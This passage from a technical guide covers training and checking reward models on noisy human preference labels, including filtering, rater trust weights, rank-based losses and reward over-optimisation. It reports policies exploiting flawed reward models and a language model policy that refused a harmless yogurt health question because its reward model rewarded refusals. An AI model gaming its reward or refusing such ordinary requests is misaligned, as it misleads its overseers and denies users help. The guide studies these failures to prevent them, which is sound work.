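| Cheetah, 10% | 652 | 642 | 550 | 562 |
| Cheetah, 30% | 473 | 440 | 182 | 295 |
| Quadruped, 10% | 575 | 568 | 460 | 326 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 313 | 216 | 195 | 156 |

Filtering by loss is inherently weak against margin noise. When the model predicts 50% for each clip, a correct label and a wrong one both have a loss of 0.69, so no threshold can separate them. On the cheetah, 30% margin noise reduced the return from 473 to 182, far more than the variation between runs would explain. On the walker, however, RIME performed better with 30% magnitude noise than with uniform flips. Li and colleagues suggest that errors concentrated on clips with high torque form a pattern that the filter can detect.

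One paper reports that at an error rate of 10%, feature-dependent errors were harder to handle than uniform flips in 83% of cases, or 20 of the 24 combinations of robot and noise type. This figure overstates the evidence, because none of the 24 differences is larger than two standard errors. The differences also aren't independent. All eight noise types for a robot are compared with the same five uniform-flip runs, so a lucky set of those runs would make all eight look harder to handle. At an error rate of 20%, feature-dependent errors were harder in only 11 of the 24 combinations. Results with uniform flips therefore don't predict how a filter will handle other errors.

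Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to remove noise. RIME came first in 6% of the cases on the cheetah, 37% on the walker and 44% on the quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did well on the walker and quadruped but badly on the cheetah. Of the other methods, RUNE was the most stable. SURF often did worst, probably because it uses its own reward model to label extra pairs and so multiplies early mistakes. A small project may be tempted to add labels in the same way.

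Errors that depend on the clips can also be less harmful than random ones. In another test, vision-language models judged images in place of the rater. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model was wrong 46% of the time, yet the policy reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform flips at the same rate. Most of its mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer has little effect on what the reward model learns. A larger model with 7% errors did worse than uniform flips at that rate (−158 compared with −22), though this result comes from a single run. None of these experiments used human raters, so they don't show which pattern people's errors follow.

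### Weighting raters by trust

If several people supply the labels, a project can estimate how far to trust each of them. Hosseini and colleagues give rater k a trust weight αₖ and change the Bradley-Terry formula to

P(rater k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ[R(A) − R(B)]))

A rater's answers count as usual if the rater's weight is positive, hardly count if it is near zero, and are reversed if it is negative. The software learns the weights and the reward model together. A rater's weight rises when their answers agree with the model's current ranking and falls when they contradict it. Raters don't have to judge the same pairs, so no queries are used to collect repeat judgments.

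Changing the sign of every reward and every weight in the formula leaves all the predictions the same, so training could settle on a reward model that prefers everything the raters dislike. To avoid this, the software starts with equal weights and a reward model that scores all clips as zero, so that the first update follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who always favoured the worse clip, this start led to the correct ranking in all 200 runs, compared with 36% of runs when the reward model started from large random scores. With one reliable rater and three who always favoured the worse clip, the same start never led to the correct ranking.

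The researchers then trained policies with four simulated raters, one of whom gave reversed answers. On a task where a robot sweeps an object into a hole, trust weighting reached a success rate of about 85%. RIME reached roughly half of that, and PEBBLE, a standard method that treats all labels equally, stayed near zero. Trust weighting has an advantage in this comparison because RIME filters labels individually and doesn't use the rater's identity. When the fourth rater answered at random instead, every method learned the task and the differences shrank.

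Another test on the walker varied the budget from 500 to 5,000 comparisons, divided among five raters. At 500 comparisons, the return was 263 with two reliable and three random raters. Replacing one random rater with one whose answers were reversed raised it to 533, because reversed answers still contain information. The difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried the corrected loss with a separate error rate for each rater. It reached a return of about 850 on the walker, compared with 950 for trust weights, and became unstable late in training. But the simulated raters followed the trust formula, which gave trust weights an advantage. Trust weights assume that errors are likely on close pairs and very rare on obvious ones, whereas the corrected loss allows for an accidental click on any pair. If real raters often misclick, the corrected loss may do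 better.

The method assumes one correct reward for everyone, so negative weights are more dangerous with real people, who may disagree for good reasons. If three owners of a kitchen robot want it fast and the fourth wants it gentle, the software could learn a negative weight for the fourth and treat each of that owner's votes for a gentle movement as a vote against it. Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent people improves a reward model, and these results can't settle that because all the raters were simulated. *RE-PO*, a method for language models, also does not assume that all labels are equally reliable.

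Trust weighting has no effect with a single rater. The software divides every weight by the largest one, so the only rater always has a weight of 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

### Comparing labels with those of similar texts

Language datasets can contain careless clicks, misread instructions and errors by AI judges all at once. Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores and leaves out the labels that fit this assumption worst. It doesn't model the different causes of error separately.

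A fixed language model first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that the software can measure how similar two texts are. The software then calculates the cost of matching label i with the reward model's prediction for text j:

cost(i, j) = squared distance between texts i and j + loss of prediction j against label i

The software uses partial optimal transport to find the best-fitting set of matches for a fixed share of the labels, κ. With 1,000 labels and κ = 0.8, it matches the equivalent of 800 labels and leaves the rest out. A "safe" label fits poorly if the reward model predicts "unsafe" for that reply and every reply close to it. The reward model trains on the matched labels, and the software repeats the matching as the predictions improve. The best value of κ was about one minus the noise rate.

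With 20% of the labels flipped, SelectiveRM explained 31%, 46% and 77% of the variance in the clean test labels of the three datasets. The strongest of the 15 other denoising methods reached 28%, 46% and 75%. Plain training reached 9%, 40% and 64%, but some of that gap may come from less confident predictions instead of worse ranking. A model that ranks every reply correctly but has learned from the flips to predict 80% and 20% would have an average error of 0.20. On the safety dataset, the average error of SelectiveRM was lower than that of plain training by the same amount, at 0.07 compared with 0.27. The improvement was smaller when the reward models were used to train a policy. On three safety tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, scores rose from 0.73 to 0.75, from 0.22 to 0.27 and from 0.66 to 0.68.

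Pan and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that errors are equally likely on all texts. Yet the flip rates they report for their own tests vary only between positive and negative labels, if at all, so the experiments don't show how SelectiveRM handles errors that depend on the text. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. If raters always prefer longer replies, for example, the wrong labels on similar texts will agree with each other.

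The quota needs an estimate of the noise rate, which Pan and colleagues get from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a trained model's predictions suggest are wrong. It flagged 4% of the labels in HelpSteer but 48% in SHP, another human-labelled dataset. If nearly half of SHP's two-way labels were random flips, its 355,456 labels would be worth only about 700 clean ones. More likely, the model can't predict many of the labels from the text, and a quota based on that figure would discard many correct ones. SelectiveRM also worked better when it compared about 512 labels at a time instead of 64, so a project with only 200 labels would be at a disadvantage.

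### Using only the order of ratings

Rating scales allow another approach, which is to trust the order of the ratings but not the distances between them. The earlier rating-based method of White and colleagues (2024) divides the range of predicted scores into bands with boundaries B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on. If a clip's total predicted reward is G, its chance of belonging to class i is proportional to

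exp(−k(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁))

where k sets how sharp the bands are. The chance is greatest in the middle of the band, so training pulls all "good" clips towards the same score, even if some are much better than others.

Kharyal and colleagues replace the bands with ranks in a method called R4. At each step, the software picks one clip from every rating class, adds up its predicted rewards and ranks the clips by the totals. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating class:

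loss = (1/n) × Σ (rank of clip i − class of clip i)²

Suppose the rater called three clips "bad" (0), "neutral" (1) and "good" (2), and the model's totals are 3.1, 2.4 and 6.0. The ranks are then 1, 0 and 2, and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. It falls to zero once the neutral clip scores above the bad one, however small the difference. Ordinary ranks jump between whole numbers and give no gradient, so the software uses "soft" ranks that change gradually. Like the STEADY filter, R4 needs no fixed boundary between good and bad.

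Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when it ranks clips in the order of their classes. The proof assumes noise-free classes, so every clip rated "good" really is better than every clip rated "neutral". In an appendix, they allow random errors and show that the loss is lowest when each clip's rank equals its average rating over many hypothetical judgments. The order is therefore still correct as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. This condition can fail if the rater's standard rises over time and better clips come later. R4 has no protection against such drift comparable to Pref-GUIDE's short windows.

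The appendix also leaves out the randomness in how the software picks clips, which matters when there are few labels. R4 uses one clip from every class at each step, so the only clip in a class is used every time, while a clip in a class of 40 is used on average once every 40 steps. If a clip were accidentally rated 0 and no other clip had that rating, it would have 40 times as much influence as a clip in the class of 40. This is a realistic risk, because some participants in the user study put only one clip in a class.

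In that study, eight people rated clips of simulated robots. Seven worked on Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, and six on Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward. They rated 159 and 115 clips, from which the researchers drew 100 ratings per person and task. Participants chose their own number of classes, between 4 and 12, could practise as long as they liked, and could skip clips. The researchers trained five reward models for each person and then a policy on each model:

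| Task | Final return with R4 | Final return with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences are statistically significant, and this is the only one of these comparisons that used human labels at a budget close to 200. But the Reacher policies were poor by the environment's reward, since the clips that participants rated scored −13.3 on average. The human study also didn't compare R4 with methods that learn from comparisons. In simulations with error-free ratings, R4 learned significantly faster than three such methods and the earlier rating-based method on three of six robot tasks, and reached higher final returns on four.

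Policies trained on simulated ratings were only slightly better than those trained on human ratings, so Kharyal and colleagues conclude that R4 is robust to human variability. But the study can't show how much noise R4 tolerates, because nobody rated the same clip twice to check consistency, and the instructions described in detail what separates good behaviour from bad. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, but these differences may reflect preferences missing from the environment's reward rather than errors.

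### Using comparisons to choose demonstrations

Noisy comparisons need not be used to train a reward model. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt studied language models trained under unreliable supervision, which they simulated using small language models and people with little time. Training on the flawed demonstrations still helped, but further training with DPO on flawed comparisons did not improve the models.

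They then used the comparisons to repair the demonstrations. The language model writes an alternative to each demonstration, the supervisor picks the better of the two, and the model trains again on the chosen versions. This worked better than DPO on mathematics, programming and safe responses to instructions. One likely reason is that a wrong comparison here only replaces one demonstration with a somewhat worse one, whereas in preference training it pushes the model away from a good answer, possibly towards something no supervisor has seen.

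A robot project could do the same if someone can demonstrate the task. The rater would compare a recorded demonstration with the robot's own attempt, and the robot would imitate whichever one the rater preferred. This approach doesn't replace a reward model when nobody can demonstrate the behaviour, such as the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot.

### Training on the 200 judgments

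For the button-pressing project, the corrected loss is the easiest of these methods to justify because it needs only one rater, removes no labels and adds a single number to the training program. A flip rate of about 10% would be a cautious setting after a pilot estimate of 14%. If the project collects ratings from 0 to 10 instead, it could use R4, but it should first merge any class with fewer than about five clips into a neighbouring one.

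The project can still use high losses to find suspicious labels, as long as a person decides what to do with each one. After the third batch, someone could look at the ten clips with the highest loss. If a clip shows an ordinary press with an odd label, the rater can judge it again, using one of the 15 queries set aside for new training clips in the last batch. If it shows something unusual, such as a press with the wrist, the label should stay, and the project should ask the rater about more clips of that kind.

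## Checking a reward model when the test labels are noisy too

Developers can test a reward model on judgments held out of the training data. But the test judgments come from the same rater, so some of them are wrong too. Even a perfect reward model will seem to make mistakes, and a wrong label can occasionally hide a real mistake.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Let a be the model's true accuracy, which is the share of test items where it agrees with the rater's settled judgment. The model matches a test label if both are right or both are wrong. If the model's errors and the rater's flips are independent, then

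measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

At the button-pressing rater's flip rate (0.137 before rounding), a perfect model would match 86% of the labels, a model that is 90% accurate would match 79%, and one that is 80% accurate would match 72%. People who overlook this limit might use their last queries trying to improve a model that is already perfect.

With 50 test labels, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 6 percentage points. To estimate the true accuracy, the project subtracts ε and divides by 1 − 2ε, which raises the standard error to about 9 points. The 95% interval for an 80% model then runs from about 63% to 97%, so the project could hardly tell a 90% model from an 80% one. If it accepted any model that matched at least 40 of the 50 labels, it would reject a perfect model 7% of the time and accept an 80% model 13% of the time.

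The accuracy a perfect model would score against noisy labels is also uncertain. A repeat agreement of 76% could come from an average flip rate anywhere from 14% to 24%, so a perfect model might match only 76% of the labels. With a pilot of 20 repeats, the range is even wider. If the flip rate were 3%, a measured accuracy of 72% would mean a true accuracy of 73%, but if it were 30%, even a perfect model would match only 70% of labels on average.

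### Repeating and spreading the test labels

Judging each test clip more than once, as in the 200-query plan, doesn't make the test more precise, but it does raise the ceiling. The table shows how often a perfect model would match three kinds of test label:

| Test label | 3% flips | 14% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Majority of three answers | 99.7% | 95% | 78% |
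| Two answers, keeping only clips where they match | 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

Repeating only the test labels that contradict the model biases the result, because a second answer can change the score only by turning a mismatch into a match. If the project replaced each contradicting label with a new answer, a model that is 80% accurate would appear to be 84% accurate, and a model that guessed would score 62%. The project should therefore decide which labels to repeat before it looks at the model's predictions.

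Test items should also come from different parts of the session. Suppose the rater's threshold for "good" rises by one point, which changes about one label in six. A model that had learned the early standard perfectly would match only 74% of labels from the end of the session. If the training and test labels all came from the end, the test wouldn't detect the shift. A project with several raters should also take test labels from all of them, since a test on one person's labels can't measure how well the model predicts the others' labels.

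The test set should not contain near-copies of training items, so clips from the same attempt should all go into either the training set or the test set. Pairs made from ratings can cause a similar problem. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, turned about 159 ratings per person into an average of 9,900 pairs. Splitting such pairs at random would put nearly every rating in both sets, and a model that had memorised an accidental rating would get credit for it in the test. Splitting the clips before forming the pairs is safer.

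### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

A reward model can do well on held-out clips and still overrate some behaviour that the policy then learns. If it overrates hovering over the button but only 1% of the test clips show hovering, the error lowers measured accuracy by less than one percentage point, yet the policy may hover all the time.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that language model policies that put a heavy weight on harmlessness refused even to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second one, not used in training, penalised them. In another dataset, the prompts really were harmful and refusing was the right response, so the fault didn't appear. A second reward model can therefore expose an error only if the test includes situations where the two models disagree.

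Errors that a reward model has learned are more dangerous than random errors in the reward. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) study right-or-wrong rewards that flip at random. They prove that the final policy is worse than one trained on clean rewards but still better than the starting policy, provided the rewards are informative. In their model, each flip is independent of the answer's content, so no wrong answer can reliably earn a high reward. A trained reward model, by contrast, gives an overrated answer the same high score every time, so the policy can learn to produce it. Pan and colleagues warn that this can happen when a reward model memorises wrong labels.

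### Experiments on over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the policy's true quality falls. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and treated its scores as the true quality. They then optimised replies against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest.

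The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the curves fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving β would let the policy move twice as far before the gold score began to fall.

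Random error in the scores can't explain the fall by itself. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors have half the variance of the true values, a reply that scores 3 points above average would be expected to have a true value 2 points above average. Choosing replies with higher scores would bring smaller gains than the scores indicate, but not an expected loss. The fall suggests that the reward models were wrong in other ways, for example about unusual replies.

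Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more training data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times didn't. Their labels contained no errors, and at a flip rate of 14% it would take about 3,800 noisy labels to provide as much information as 2,000 clean ones. The threshold won't carry over to simpler reward models, since about 180 human comparisons were enough in the delivery game of Knox and colleagues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well, which is a point in favour of held-out tests.

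Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated this type of experiment with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained five reward models on the same data and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If four models give a reply 8 points and one gives it 2, the average is 6.8 but the lowest score is 2. With the lowest score, the policy therefore gains little from a reply that even one model scores low.

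With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the two cautious methods did not. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods needed a KL penalty of only 0.01, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

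These results come from datasets with far more than 200 labels. Even with a quarter of the labels flipped, the main dataset of 46,000 comparisons was equivalent to about 11,500 clean ones. The flips were also random, as they are in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). A consistent labelling error could mislead all five models in the same way, and using the lowest score would not protect against that. The button-pressing project could still use the lowest score with little extra work, because it already trains an ensemble to choose its queries.

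Later studies show that better labels can improve the policy, but that test accuracy only roughly predicts the policy's quality. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that a policy did better when its reward model had learned only from the pairs classed as robust than when it had learned from the whole dataset. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, low scores were some indication of a poor policy, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some top-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy when they and the policy started from different language models. A project should therefore also measure accuracy on clips from its current policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly distinguishes accuracy on the policy's own outputs from accuracy on other outputs.

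### Ranking whole attempts

Some errors only become visible over a whole attempt at the task, which researchers call a trajectory. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure whether a reward function ranks trajectories as a person does:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

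In one example, a reward function gives a safe drive 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points and so ranks above the parked car, but most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward function agrees with most people on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient weights every pair equally, even though the one wrong pair here involves a risk of crashing.

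Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one, so noisy labels limit it too. If each comparison's label has an independent 14% chance of being flipped, a perfect reward function would score about 0.72.

Muslimani and colleagues found that, in a small grid game, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those based on 1,200. Probably nobody ranked 1,200 trajectories by hand, so this result likely shows how few are enough when the ranking has no errors. Muslimani and colleagues also stress that the trajectories must be varied, because similar ones can't expose errors in other situations. Kharyal and colleagues report the coefficient for R4 as well, but they compare the learned reward with the simulator's reward, which a project that relies on human judgment doesn't have.

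The 2026 study tested the coefficient on a simulated moon lander. Eleven practitioners tuned the weights of a reward function, and the researchers compared each reward function with one person's judgments of 148 pairs. They then trained policies on all eleven. Policies trained on the three reward functions with coefficients below 0.6 never landed on the pad. Between 0.6 and 0.74, the coefficient was almost useless for predicting success, since a reward function with 0.68 had a success rate of 0% and one with 0.62 had 100%. The reward functions with the three highest coefficients, from 0.75 to 0.81, had success rates of 60%, 100% and 99%. With 148 pairs, the standard error of a coefficient in this range is about 0.06, so small differences mean little. A low coefficient is a good reason to reject a reward model, but accepting one takes more evidence than a fairly high coefficient.

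### Retraining on resampled labels

The same study shows that results can depend heavily on the random seed. Muslimani and colleagues used the 148 labels to train ten reward models with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, each from a different seed, and then trained policies on each reward model. The average success rate was 50%, with a standard error of 17 percentage points. With ten results between 0% and 100%, the standard error can be that large only if about half of the reward models produced policies that succeeded nearly every time and the rest produced policies that almost never did. Someone who trained only one reward model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the labels.

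A project can find out how much its result depends on particular labels by resampling them:

1. Draw 200 labels at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it. Some labels will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all. Labels for the same clip should stay together.
2. Train a reward model and a policy on this set.
3. Repeat this about ten times and compare what the policies do.
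4. For reference, retrain several times on the original labels with different random seeds.

If the policies vary much more with resampled labels than with new seeds, the result depends on a small number of labels. For example, if three of ten policies press the button with the wrist, someone should check the labels of the clips that show wrist presses. Training ten policies on a real arm would take too long, but the project could retrain only the reward models and compare their scores for clips from the finished policy.

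Resampling can't reveal an error that most of the labels share. If the rater always accepts a touch as a press, all ten policies will learn to touch the button, and their agreement will look reassuring even though the labels are wrong.

### Judging the trained policy afresh

The most direct check is to have people judge new recordings of the finished policy. The project should mix them with recordings of an earlier policy, in random order and without saying which is which, so that any drift in the judgments affects both sets. The 200-query plan leaves no judgments for this, but a second person could judge 40 short clips in about six minutes.

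Noise also affects judgments of a policy's clips. At a 14% flip rate, a flawless policy would get a "good" label on only 86% of its clips. A small sample can easily miss rare failures. If the policy fails in 5% of attempts, a sample of 20 clips has a 36% chance of containing no failures, and it takes 59 clips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A bad policy also doesn't prove that the reward model is bad, because the reinforcement learning may have failed. The project can check which is the problem by using the reward model to score the policy's failures and some successful presses. If the failures score higher, the reward model is wrong. If they score lower, the policy has probably not trained for long enough or has got stuck. Muslimani and colleagues point out that evaluating reward functions by training policies takes a lot of computing. It can also lead people to tailor the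 reward to one learning algorithm or one version of the task.

### Signs of noise, drift and too few labels

When a reward model does badly, the checks can help to find the cause:

| Check | Random noise | Drift | Too few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated clips | Answers change in both directions | Answers change mostly in one direction | Most answers stay the same |
| Test accuracy | Much higher on clips with two matching answers than on single labels | Lower when training and test labels come from different parts of the session | Still rising as the project adds training labels |
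| Retraining | More labels make the models agree, but slowly | Leaving out the first or last batch changes the scores in one direction | Models disagree even about clear-cut clips |

Random noise and too few labels both increase sampling error, so they can look the same in the reward model's results. The best way to tell them apart is to show raters some clips again. If a rater gives the same answer 95% of the time, random noise adds little of the error, and the project needs more labels or a simpler reward model.

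A change in accuracy is not a reliable sign of drift. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), random labels lowered reward models' benchmark accuracy, while a systematic shift in the labels barely changed it. With half the labels random, accuracy was 76% on one benchmark and 63% on another. Accuracy fell more on reasoning questions than on safety questions, possibly because the safety preferences were more clear-cut. A reward model that still identifies obvious failures but can't rank decent attempts may therefore have learned from noisy labels, though too few labels can produce the same pattern.

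With 200 judgments, these signs can reveal only large problems. If the cause remains unclear, the rater could judge 20 of the training clips again, which would help detect both noise and drift.
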